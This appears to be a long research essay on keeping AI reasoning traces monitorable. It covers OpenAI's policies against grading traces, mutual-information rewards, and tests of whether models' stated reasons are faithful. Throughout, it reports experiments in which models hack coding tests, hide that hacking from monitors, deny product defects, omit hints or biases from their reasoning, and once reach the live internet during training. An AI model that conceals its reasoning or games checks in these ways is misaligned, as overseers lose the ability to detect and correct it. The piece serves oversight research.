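The main objection is that the rule discards a training signal. Developers could use *process supervision*, which grades the steps of reasoning as well as, or instead of, the result. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They think it "plausible, though far from clear" that some forms could substantially improve a model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. If a method improved alignment dramatically and reduced monitorability only a little, they say, developers might decide that the tradeoff was worthwhile.

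A defender of the strict rule can reply that the benefit would be hard to verify. If a developer grades the reasoning and the traces then show fewer bad intentions, the model may be reasoning better or may only be writing traces that look better. The traces could have helped the developer tell which, but grading them has made them unreliable evidence. This reply is strong when the traces are the main evidence of improvement, and weaker if the developer can show that the model also behaves better in situations it doesn't recognize as tests.

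Korbak and colleagues wrote that researchers did not yet have a good understanding of which kinds and amounts of optimization pressure on reasoning traces were tolerable, and the question remains open. A strict rule against such pressure is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but better measurements could justify relaxing it.

### What developers have committed to

OpenAI has a stated policy against directly grading traces while it trains reasoning models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains the policy by saying that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. The company says its earlier work showed that this can happen. It also discloses that it accidentally broke the policy while training several released models. It says the policy stands, though it commits only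 to "aim to avoid" such grading.

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a *safety case*, the kind of organized, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

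A rule about what graders can see is easier to enforce than a rule about what they score. An engineer can check which text a grader receives, but would struggle to prove that a grader ignored a trace it had seen. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines still call for graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments. A grader can often detect such exploits from the model's code and actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once a model is in use.

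OpenAI reads the traces and acts on them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated investigators that examine a model's actions along with whatever reasoning is available. When they report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. That is a good result for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the trace contributed, because OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's activations as the first layer.

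OpenAI has taken up other advice from Korbak and colleagues, who wanted developers to measure monitorability and consider the scores when deciding on training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on monitorability, but that the proposal does not settle how to enforce the limits.

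A developer can make a reasoning trace less informative without letting any grader see it. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, cited a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. This account is secondhand, and it concerns how a model reasons, which a ban on grading traces wouldn't change. Korbak and colleagues, who had anticipated something like this, suggested that a developer considering a new architecture without a monitorable trace should weigh whether to proceed, and explain the decision in the safety report it publishes with the model.

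Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also helped write that paper. They signed as individuals, so their names do not commit either company to a rule against grading.

### A research agent under the rule

Under this rule, the laboratory choosing between a cheaper training method and a new test may grade the agent's recommendation once results come in. It may also grade the report that argues for the recommendation, but not the agent's deliberation. The people or models who grade the report must not have read the deliberation, because their opinion of it will affect the grade.

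The funding committee can read both the agent's reasoning trace and its report. Suppose the agent dwells in the trace on the committee's fondness for projects that save money but never mentions it in the report. The committee can then ask for a second opinion or turn the project down. But the laboratory has to keep that refusal out of the training data. If the agent's reward falls whenever a committee that has read the trace rejects a proposal, the committee is acting as a grader, and the agent may learn to stop mentioning the committee's preferences in its trace.

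The rule does nothing to make the report itself more faithful. The trace only gives readers something to compare it with.

How much overseers learn from the comparison will depend on the kind of fault. Steering a research program toward a hidden end over many months would take planning, and there is some reason to expect that planning to appear in the trace, because the model may need to write it out. A taste for fashionable topics could stay in the activations and out of the trace, because preferring one abstract to another may take very little sequential reasoning. For much of research taste, then, overseers would be relying on propensity, the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

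The lack of this training signal is also most harmful in this kind of work. Outcomes arrive slowly, whereas an expert could mark the weak steps in the agent's deliberation the same day.

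## The case for training the reasoning toward a better target

An expert who marks the weak steps in a research agent's reasoning provides information that outcomes won't reveal for years. Discarding that information makes sense if rewarding a reasoning trace always corrupts it. The opposing view is that the damage comes only from rewarding reasoning for looking good or penalizing it for looking bad. Rewarding some other property of the trace might leave it honest, or even make it more honest.

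People who hold this view also doubt that an ungraded trace stays informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that training shapes a trace to help produce a high-reward output, which doesn't guarantee that the trace keeps the information a monitor needs. They rewarded small models for passing flawed automatic checks in mathematics and in translating theorems into formal language. Nobody graded the traces, but the models learned to exploit the flaws while writing what read like genuine work, and a monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Yan and Hewitt's models had done much the same.

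*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that rewarding only verifiable answers can make reasoning traces easier to monitor, though the gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard. Developers who rely on this improvement are relying on a side effect, because the reward doesn't target monitorability.

### Grading the steps

Process supervision, which grades each step of the reasoning, began in mathematics, where a person can check a solution line by line. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared it with grading only the final answers to school-level word problems. The two methods produced about as many correct answers, but with process supervision, fewer of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of solutions to harder problems and trained a reward model on the labels.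 This model picked correct solutions out of a large pool more reliably than one trained on final answers.

Lightman and colleagues thought process supervision was safer as well as more accurate. In a passage quoted on the LessWrong page for Korbak and colleagues' paper, they argued that it rewards good reasoning directly, while an outcome is only a proxy that a model can learn to exploit. They also expected it to produce more interpretable reasoning, because the model follows a process that people have endorsed. But their main experiment used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so it provides little evidence about how sustained optimization pressure affects a trace.

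Grading reasoning steps is appealing for research because the feedback doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Tong and colleagues could train Scientific Judge only on papers old enough to have citations. A grader of steps could immediately flag that an agent has assumed a small model's result will hold for a large one, or has ignored a failed replication. The feedback is also more specific, because a project's failure after three years doesn't show which of the agent's forty steps was wrong.

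Most steps in a research argument are harder to check than steps in a proof. An expert can verify a line of algebra, but has no similar check for a claim like "this is the main bottleneck in the field." An expert who grades that claim will partly be grading how convincing it sounds, and process supervision then becomes an approval reward on the trace. Even a valid step may not be one the model relied on, since a model can settle on an answer first and construct a good argument afterwards. Korbak and colleagues use "process supervision" broadly enough to include rewards for short traces, a certain style and the absence of offensive content, none of which concerns whether the reasoning is correct.

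### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

Anwar and colleagues propose a target that needs no grader. They reward a reasoning trace for how much it reveals about the model's output. They aim to keep as much information about the output in the trace as possible, because developers cannot list in advance every kind of misbehavior they will want to detect.

Their measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt $x$, a trace $z$ and an output $o$, it is

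$$I(O;Z \mid X=x) = \sum_{z,o} p(z,o \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid x,z)}{p(o \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the laboratory asks its funding question many times. Half the traces argue for the cheaper training method and half for the new test, and the recommendations also split evenly.

| How often the recommendation matches the trace | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
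| 0% | 1 bit |

At 50%, reading the trace doesn't help a reader guess the recommendation. At 100%, the trace reveals which of two equally likely recommendations the model will make, which is one bit of information. The last row illustrates a problem that Anwar and colleagues warn about with a similar example. If the model always argues for the project it is about to reject, a reader who knows the pattern can predict every choice, so the information is still one bit, because the measure doesn't depend on what the words mean. The measure also falls to zero if the model recommends the same project every time, because a reader can then predict the recommendation without the trace.

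To turn this into a reward, they sample a group of $n$ answers to each prompt and check how much likelier each output is after its own trace than after the group's traces on average:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x,z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x,z_k)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose the output is a single token. Four of eight traces make the model 90% likely to recommend the cheaper method and the other four make it 10% likely, for an average of 50%. Recommending the cheaper method after a trace that favors it earns $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. Recommending it after a trace that favors the test earns about −1.61. If all eight traces were vague and left the probability at 50%, every output would earn 0.

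The full objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathrm{LCVaR}_{0.75}(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\chi^2}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. LCVaR directs the training toward the least informative three quarters of the traces. In practice, the researchers cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so a trace that is already very informative gains nothing by becoming more so. A model therefore can't raise its score by perfecting its best traces and neglecting the rest.

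The constraint limits how far training may change the outputs that follow a given trace, but the model can still change which traces it writes. Without the constraint, the model could raise its mutual information by attaching new private meanings to old words. For a choice between two options, the divergence is the sum of $(\text{new}-\text{old})^2/\text{old}$ over the options. If a trace used to lead to the cheaper method 90% of the time and now does so 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.11. If the figure drops to 50%, the divergence is 1.78. The main experiments set the limit $\epsilon$ between 0.4 and 1.

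### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues first tried this on models whose traces they had deliberately made worse.

They damaged the reasoning traces of one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, by training it on science questions with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long responses. They measured the damage with a scale from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). A language model rates each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training for mutual information then recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. It recovered 42% on a broad set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics, neither of which was in the training data.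 These are changes of a few tenths of a point on a scale where every model scored above 3. In the appendix, the repaired model scores 3.47 on the science questions, slightly below the damaged model's 3.48 in the main text, so the two sets of scores don't seem to be comparable.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, had also learned to obfuscate under pressure from a monitor. Its training rewarded code that passed two visible tests and traces that the monitor did not flag. The researchers picked the training run with the most hacking, meaning code that passed the visible tests but failed the full set.

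Training on documents, rather than rewards, damaged the remaining model, GPT-OSS-120B, which played a customer-support agent. Its developers fine-tuned it first on synthetic text that led it to deny known product defects, and then on text about a monitor that looked for signs of such concealment.

| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks, or denials of a real defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
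| Correct code, or honest disclosure | 11.2% | 48.6% | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Share of the misbehavior that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of how much misbehavior an overseer would still miss. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all coding answers to about 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of answers about defective products to about 2%. No one had told either model to stop misbehaving, and the reward contained no labels for good or bad behavior.

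The improvement in behavior is surprising because the reward does not favor good behavior. A model can make its traces more predictive by continuing to hack and admitting it, which Anwar and colleagues call *revelation*, or by switching to honest work and describing it accurately, which they call *replacement*. Most of the change in the coding model was replacement. When the researchers had the damaged model write code from the repaired model's traces, it solved 47.6% of the tasks, close to the repaired model's 48.2% with the same traces. With its own traces, the damaged model solved 12.0%. So nearly all of the improvement came from the traces, and the damaged model could already write good code after honest reasoning. A model with no honest strategy available might keep hacking and admit it in its traces.

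The constraint was worth keeping in the coding experiment. When the researchers removed it, hacking fell further, to 10.7%, but the model solved only 20.7% of the tasks and the monitor raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest answers. In the support experiment, removing it eliminated denials.

Both results warrant caution. The coding monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. The support model's denials fell to 14% earlier in training but then rose again, and the final figure varied a good deal between runs. The researchers could not get two other models to learn the support agent's obfuscation in the first place. They say it is still unknown whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

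### Models with nothing to repair

Anwar and colleagues also applied their method to ordinary models, which tests whether it is useful to developers who have no damage to repair. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests and had two monitors predict, from part of the trace, whether the rest of the response would be safe. On the set with the largest gains, one monitor's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2% and the other's from 63.8% to 74.6%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On the other two sets, accuracy rose by between three and six points. Unsafe responses became rarer on two of the sets and stayed about as common on the third, so the monitors' gains did not depend on the model becoming safer.

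A separate test asked whether the trace had more influence on the answer after training. The researchers cut traces off at successive points, let the model finish many times from each, and looked for passages that shifted the probability of the original answer by more than ten percentage points. On ethical dilemmas with a prompt that nudged the model toward one answer, the share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 24% to 32%, so about two thirds still had none. The traces also became more than twice as long, which gave them more chances to contain an influential passage, and they had fewer such passages for their length. The researchers had also chosen when to stop training after seeing that further training made the traces much wordier.

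### Whether a trace that predicts a choice also explains it

The system described earlier recommends the cheaper method because similar projects did well, but tells its overseers that the method removes a bottleneck. Suppose it writes about the bottleneck in its trace whenever it is going to recommend the cheaper method, and about measurement whenever it is going to recommend the test. The trace then predicts the choice perfectly, so the system earns the full reward for mutual information without ever mentioning the real reason. Traces written to win approval could therefore score very well, as long as each choice has its own pitch. The reward would discourage only pitches that could precede any recommendation.

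Anwar and colleagues accept the underlying point in their earlier paper, noting that an explanation made up after the decision, or a trace that contains excerpts of the output, also carries mutual information with the output. They also show that this information is the sum of two parts: what the trace reveals about the property a monitor cares about, such as whether the code is a hack, and what it reveals about the rest of the output once that property is known. Because the reward is for the total, a model can raise it by describing details of the output unrelated to hacking. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Learning to Be Monitored*. The information in a trace is also useful only if the monitor can extract it, which is why *Monitoring Monitorability* treats monitorability as two-sided.

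The experiment in which the damaged model continued the repaired model's traces is the best reply to all this. Swapping the trace changed the code, so the traces helped cause the output. But a trace can affect the output and still leave out what caused the trace. A model's bias toward famous laboratories might lead it to write a paragraph about bottlenecks that doesn't mention the bias, and that paragraph might then lead to the recommendation.

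Fu and colleagues show how hard it is to check for such omitted causes, even with an experiment. Suppose a line in the prompt mentions that the committee likes cheap projects. The system recommends the cheaper method in 80 of 100 runs with the line and in 40 of 100 without it, so the line caused at least 40 of the 80 recommendations. A monitor reads the traces and finds signs of the line's influence in 48 of the 80. If the line caused exactly 40, the monitor could have caught all of them or as few as eight, with its other detections falling on recommendations the system would have made anyway. Its detection rate for the
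recommendations the line caused could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and more runs would not narrow that range. The uncertainty disappears only if the system never recommends the cheaper method without the line.

Their own training targets causes directly. They built pairs of prompts, with and without an added influence, and trained models to describe in the trace how they had used or rejected that influence. In one version, the model imitates traces written by a copy of itself that was given extra guidance. In another, it learns from the guided copy's feedback on its own traces. A third uses reinforcement learning with language models as judges. All three generally made the influence easier to detect, but the optimistic and pessimistic bounds did not always improve together. In one case the optimistic score rose by 12 points and the pessimistic one fell by 6. The method also trains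 disclosure only for influences that someone thought to plant, the limitation that Anwar and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A model might also learn to game a reward for mutual information. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B, in its prompt, that an evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and estimated mutual information rose by about a quarter. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of the answers, and the researchers conclude that current models mostly don't exploit the reward. That seems fair for deliberate exploitation, but repeating the answer in a trace makes the answer easier to predict without revealing any more about the reasons for it.

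### Which rewards on traces do harm

The earlier paper compares three rewards on the same tasks, which helps separate harmful trace rewards from harmless ones. The researchers trained models on the flawed task reward alone, then added a reward for traces that a monitor judged innocent, and then also added the reward for mutual information. Adding the reward for the monitor's approval made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. Adding the mutual information reward kept the monitor's accuracy high on coding and mathematics, where hacking disappeared or never emerged. It reduced hacking on theorem translation but did not end it.

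The difference follows from the earlier payoffs, in which a hack earned 10, honest work earned 7, and concealment cost $c$ and risked a penalty $P$ with probability $q$. Add a bonus $B$ for informative traces. Honest work and open hacking both receive it. If concealed hacking does not, concealment beats honest work only when

$$c + qP + B < 3.$$

With $c = 1$ and a monitor that never catches a concealed hack, a bonus above 2 can make honest work the better option, but no penalty can. The developer still needs a penalty or a repaired task, because with the bonus alone an open hack would earn $10 + B$ and honest work $7 + B$. If the concealed hack comes with an innocent trace distinctive enough to earn the bonus, $B$ cancels out and the earlier threshold applies again.

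A developer could check whether a trace reward gives a lower score to a truthful account of the behavior that the task reward favors. A penalty for flagged reasoning does this whenever that behavior is a hack. A length penalty does it if a full account takes many words, even though the penalty does not depend on how the trace looks. That may be why compression damaged the first of the repaired models. A reward for mutual information does not penalize a truthful account, so it is compatible with honesty, though a false account may score just as well.

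The same experiments expose a problem with judging traces by how complete they seem. These are the coverage scores, out of 4, that a language model gave at the end of training:

| Rewards | Coding | Mathematics | Translating theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor's approval and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

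Rewarding the monitor's approval doubled the traces' coverage in coding and raised it by half in mathematics, while the monitor became worse at spotting hacks. Emmons and colleagues say that their scale does not test faithfulness or resistance to evasion, and these results support that. The results also weaken the evidence from the compressed model, which rests on the same scale.

Another approach supervises the process without reading the trace. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a method from the startup Goodfire that uses probes of a model's activations to reward it for reaching an answer in the right way. Under ordinary training, models that had access to an answer file and instructions not to open it learned to look almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces such cheating, though it has tested the method only on models about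 one three-hundredth the size of the most advanced ones. The method doesn't grade the trace directly, but it puts optimization pressure on the activations instead, and OpenAI relies on probes of activations as the first layer of its own monitoring.

Korbak and colleagues, who did the most to popularize the case for protecting traces, allow for experiments of this kind. They make an exception for training that greatly improves alignment and only slightly reduces monitorability, and they warn that research strategies that preserve traces unconditionally may miss productive opportunities. Grading traces makes them unreliable evidence of such an improvement. A laboratory that trained its research agent on expert marks for each step would therefore have to compare the agent's choices before and after training, on questions where the laboratory already knew which considerations should matter.

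## The case for testing choices instead of trusting the reasons given

A laboratory can make that comparison without believing anything the agent writes. On a third view, overseers should be equally skeptical of every stated reason, whether training rewarded the reasoning, penalized it or left it alone. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of models' answers to questions about affordable housing, recommends treating explanations "as objects requiring validation rather than as evidence in themselves".

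Much of the support for this view comes from experiments in which models' stated reasons left out real influences on their answers, even though the experimenters had not rewarded the models for hiding anything.

### Influences that models leave out

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Models changed their answers to fit but did not mention the features in their reasoning.

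In 2025 Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation may still be unfaithful. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this in their traces less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that these models had not been trained against a monitor.

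Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose parameters are public. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Another model, acting as judge, found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and had little to do with their size. It also depended on the hint:

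| What the hint said about the answer | Switches | Trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from an answer key, through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

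The models admitted to using illicit information more often than they admitted to deferring to someone. This is a problem for research funding, where an agent is more likely to defer to its committee's known preferences than to find illicit information.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Classifying the same cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

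Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A rough keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The models were asked only to choose an answer, so leaving out the hint was not necessarily concealment. Still, an overseer who read only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgments in the traces.

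Leaving out an influence does not always make an account false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from experiments on fairly small models, that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint that influenced the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider a fact, and the trace might accurately describe that fact and its role. *Monitoring Monitorability* makes a related argument that, for most purposes, overseers need only identify particular properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. That is reasonable for catching sabotage, but a funding committee has a harder task because it wants to evaluate the reasons themselves.

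Models also leave out influences in decisions more ordinary than artificial tests with planted hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed features that might matter, then produced pairs of applications that differed in one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, yet cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. Most of the effects were between two and six points, too small to notice in any single decision. To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the method found 85% of them.

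Research agents have similar habits. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked two automated research systems to pick four datasets from a list of 20 to test a new method, and shuffled the list each time. One system, Agent Laboratory, picked the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a selection. Random picking would do that about once in 4,845 tries. The other, The AI Scientist v2, chose from the easiest fifth of the datasets 18% of the time when it saw no earlier results, and 47.1% of the time when it saw the best scores so far. A good scientist would not defend either habit in a paper. In the same study, an AI auditor given only the finished papers detected flaws like these with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code.

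### Changing the fact that a reason cites

Raising a project's cost to see whether the recommendation changes is a *counterfactual test*. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) defines faithfulness by such tests, which change the facts described as decisive in the reasoning.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such tests. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model gave the wrong range for the numbers produced by a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent proposed that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation includes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2 in computing fees.

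The same method can test a research agent's rationale. In this invented example, an agent says it chose a project because its data are cheap. The laboratory raises the price of the data from $10,000 to $100,000 in 20 otherwise identical briefs, and the agent still chooses the project in 19 of them. To interpret that result, the laboratory also needs to give the agent the original brief 20 times and count how often it chooses the project. The first row of the table shows this result, and the other rows show different results the laboratory might have seen.

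| Chose it at the original price | Chose it at the higher price | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The low price made little or no difference |
| 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | The low price mattered a great deal |
| 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | The choice is unstable, and price has no visible effect |

The first result is good evidence that the agent did not need cheap data to choose this project, but it does not prove that price never matters. With one change in 20, the true rate of change could be as high as about 25%. Even $100,000 might be small compared with the expected benefit. Or the agent may have had two sufficient reasons, so that the low price decided the original choice and something else decided it once the price rose. The laboratory could investigate by raising the price further, or by removing the project's other advantages at the same time.

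The laboratory should read the new rationales too. If the agent now praises the quality of the data, which it had never mentioned, it may be finding reasons for a choice it would make anyway. But the test does not show what produced the choice, or whether the project is bad.

The agent should write a rationale in both conditions, because writing one can change its choice. In the housing study, asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices the researchers examined.

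*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) applied counterfactual tests to decisions about whether to halt a risky deployment. When a rationale relied on weighing expected costs and benefits, changing the relevant facts moved the decision in the predicted direction in 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers raised the probability of harm, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in at least 92% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A rationale can be faithful despite this mismatch, since a model can take the higher risk into account and still judge that the benefits outweigh it. A fair test therefore has to change something that the rationale presents as decisive.

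Overseers can also run counterfactual tests on influences that the agent never mentioned. Luo and colleagues gave the research systems' selection mechanisms five completed research attempts, ranked from best to worst. They reversed the attempts' scores on the final test data and left the other scores alone. Good scientific practice reserves those data for a last check, so the reversal should not have affected the selection. In both systems, the mechanism favored attempts with high test scores even when their other results were weak.

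Some influences, such as an agent's suspicion that it is being tested, are hard to change by editing a brief. Internal activations might provide a second source of evidence about these. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports that probes of activations still detected hacking after models had learned to write harmless-looking traces. But Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading activations did not help an AI analyst predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behavior.

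### Making the reason predict something

A good explanation should also help people predict what the agent will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed other models one decision by the model under study, such as whether a patient has heart disease. These predictors then guessed its decision about a slightly different patient, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

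$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

$A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If an explanation raises $A$ from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so its score is 0.30. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

This counts against dismissing stated reasons altogether. It is also more encouraging than a 2023 finding by Chen and colleagues, described in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), that models' explanations convinced people without helping them predict the models' behavior. But Mayne and colleagues found that for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, every predictor guessed wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures.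 When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

An AI system's past choices can sometimes be used to predict new ones without relying on its explanations. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted a statistical model to language models' earlier decisions between pairs of options, and it predicted new decisions well. The feature that a language model named as most important did not always match the one that best explained its choice. A laboratory with a long record of an agent's recommendations could use the same method to look for a preference the agent has never stated.

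All these predictions concern the agent's behavior. A laboratory can also require the agent to include in its rationale predictions about research results that will arrive soon. For example, if an agent says that a training method removes a bottleneck, it might have to give the probability that the method will halve memory use on a small model within two weeks.

One common penalty for such forecasts is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An agent that says 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if memory use halves and 0.64 if it does not. An agent that says 50% gets 0.25 either way. An agent does best on average by stating the probability it believes. The laboratory should record the forecast before the experiment and ask the agent to forecast a result that someone who doubted the rationale would not expect.

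This prediction test can show that a stated reason is sound, but not that it led the agent to its choice. An agent might choose a project because it comes from a famous laboratory, cite its memory use as the reason, and still forecast that memory use correctly.

### Carrying out what the agent rejected

To find out whether an agent chooses well, a laboratory needs to know what would have happened to the projects the agent rejected. Three successes out of five chosen projects are not evidence of skill if three in five of the rejected projects would also have succeeded. The laboratory can check by carrying out some of the rejected projects, which it should select at random to keep its own judgement out of the comparison. These projects need the same staff and computers as the chosen ones, and whoever judges the results should not know which projects the agent chose.

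Research results are slow and noisy, which makes this the most expensive of the tests. If 60% of chosen projects and 40% of rejected ones would succeed, a laboratory would need to run about 97 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few laboratories could afford that many full-sized projects. They could run small pilots instead, though a promising pilot may not lead to a useful result.

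Counterfactual tests avoid the wait because they need only the agent's choices. A laboratory could therefore run them on every important recommendation and reserve the comparison for a sample of cheaper projects.

### Critics and debate

Independent critics can look for errors that the laboratory did not think to test. An agent that recommends a project and answers questions about it plays the role researchers call a *consultant*. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. In the experiments with people, many errors arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent would have a reason to bring up.

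Debate may work better for human judges than for AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people overcome mistaken prior beliefs, but most of the weaker AI judges did not improve comparably, and some became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about weak judges. A laboratory that wants to replace its human committee with a cheap model should first test that model as a judge.

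A debate about a project is mainly about whether the case for it is sound. An opponent can show that cheap data are a poor reason to fund a project, but it is less able to show that the price did not influence the agent. It can still suggest tests, such as changing the price or removing a famous author's name. Questioning the agent can also help. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking models follow-up questions, and showing a monitor the reasoning behind their replies, often made their behavior substantially easier to monitor.

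### When the test becomes a reward

A developer who trusts these tests will be tempted to train on them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded traces that let another model predict how the answer would change when the question was altered. For example, if an expert's opinion had swayed the model, the trace should make clear that the answer would change without that opinion. The model could keep deferring to the expert and still earn the reward by saying so in the trace.

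This raised monitoring performance by 35 points on questions with planted cues, but raised prediction accuracy by only 2 points on more general variations. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an answer instead of for one. The models' explanations had become much better at disclosing the kind of influence used in training, but only slightly better at disclosing influences in general.

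Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their own behavior. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Training the models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular change would alter their behavior worked better and carried over to new kinds of prompts.

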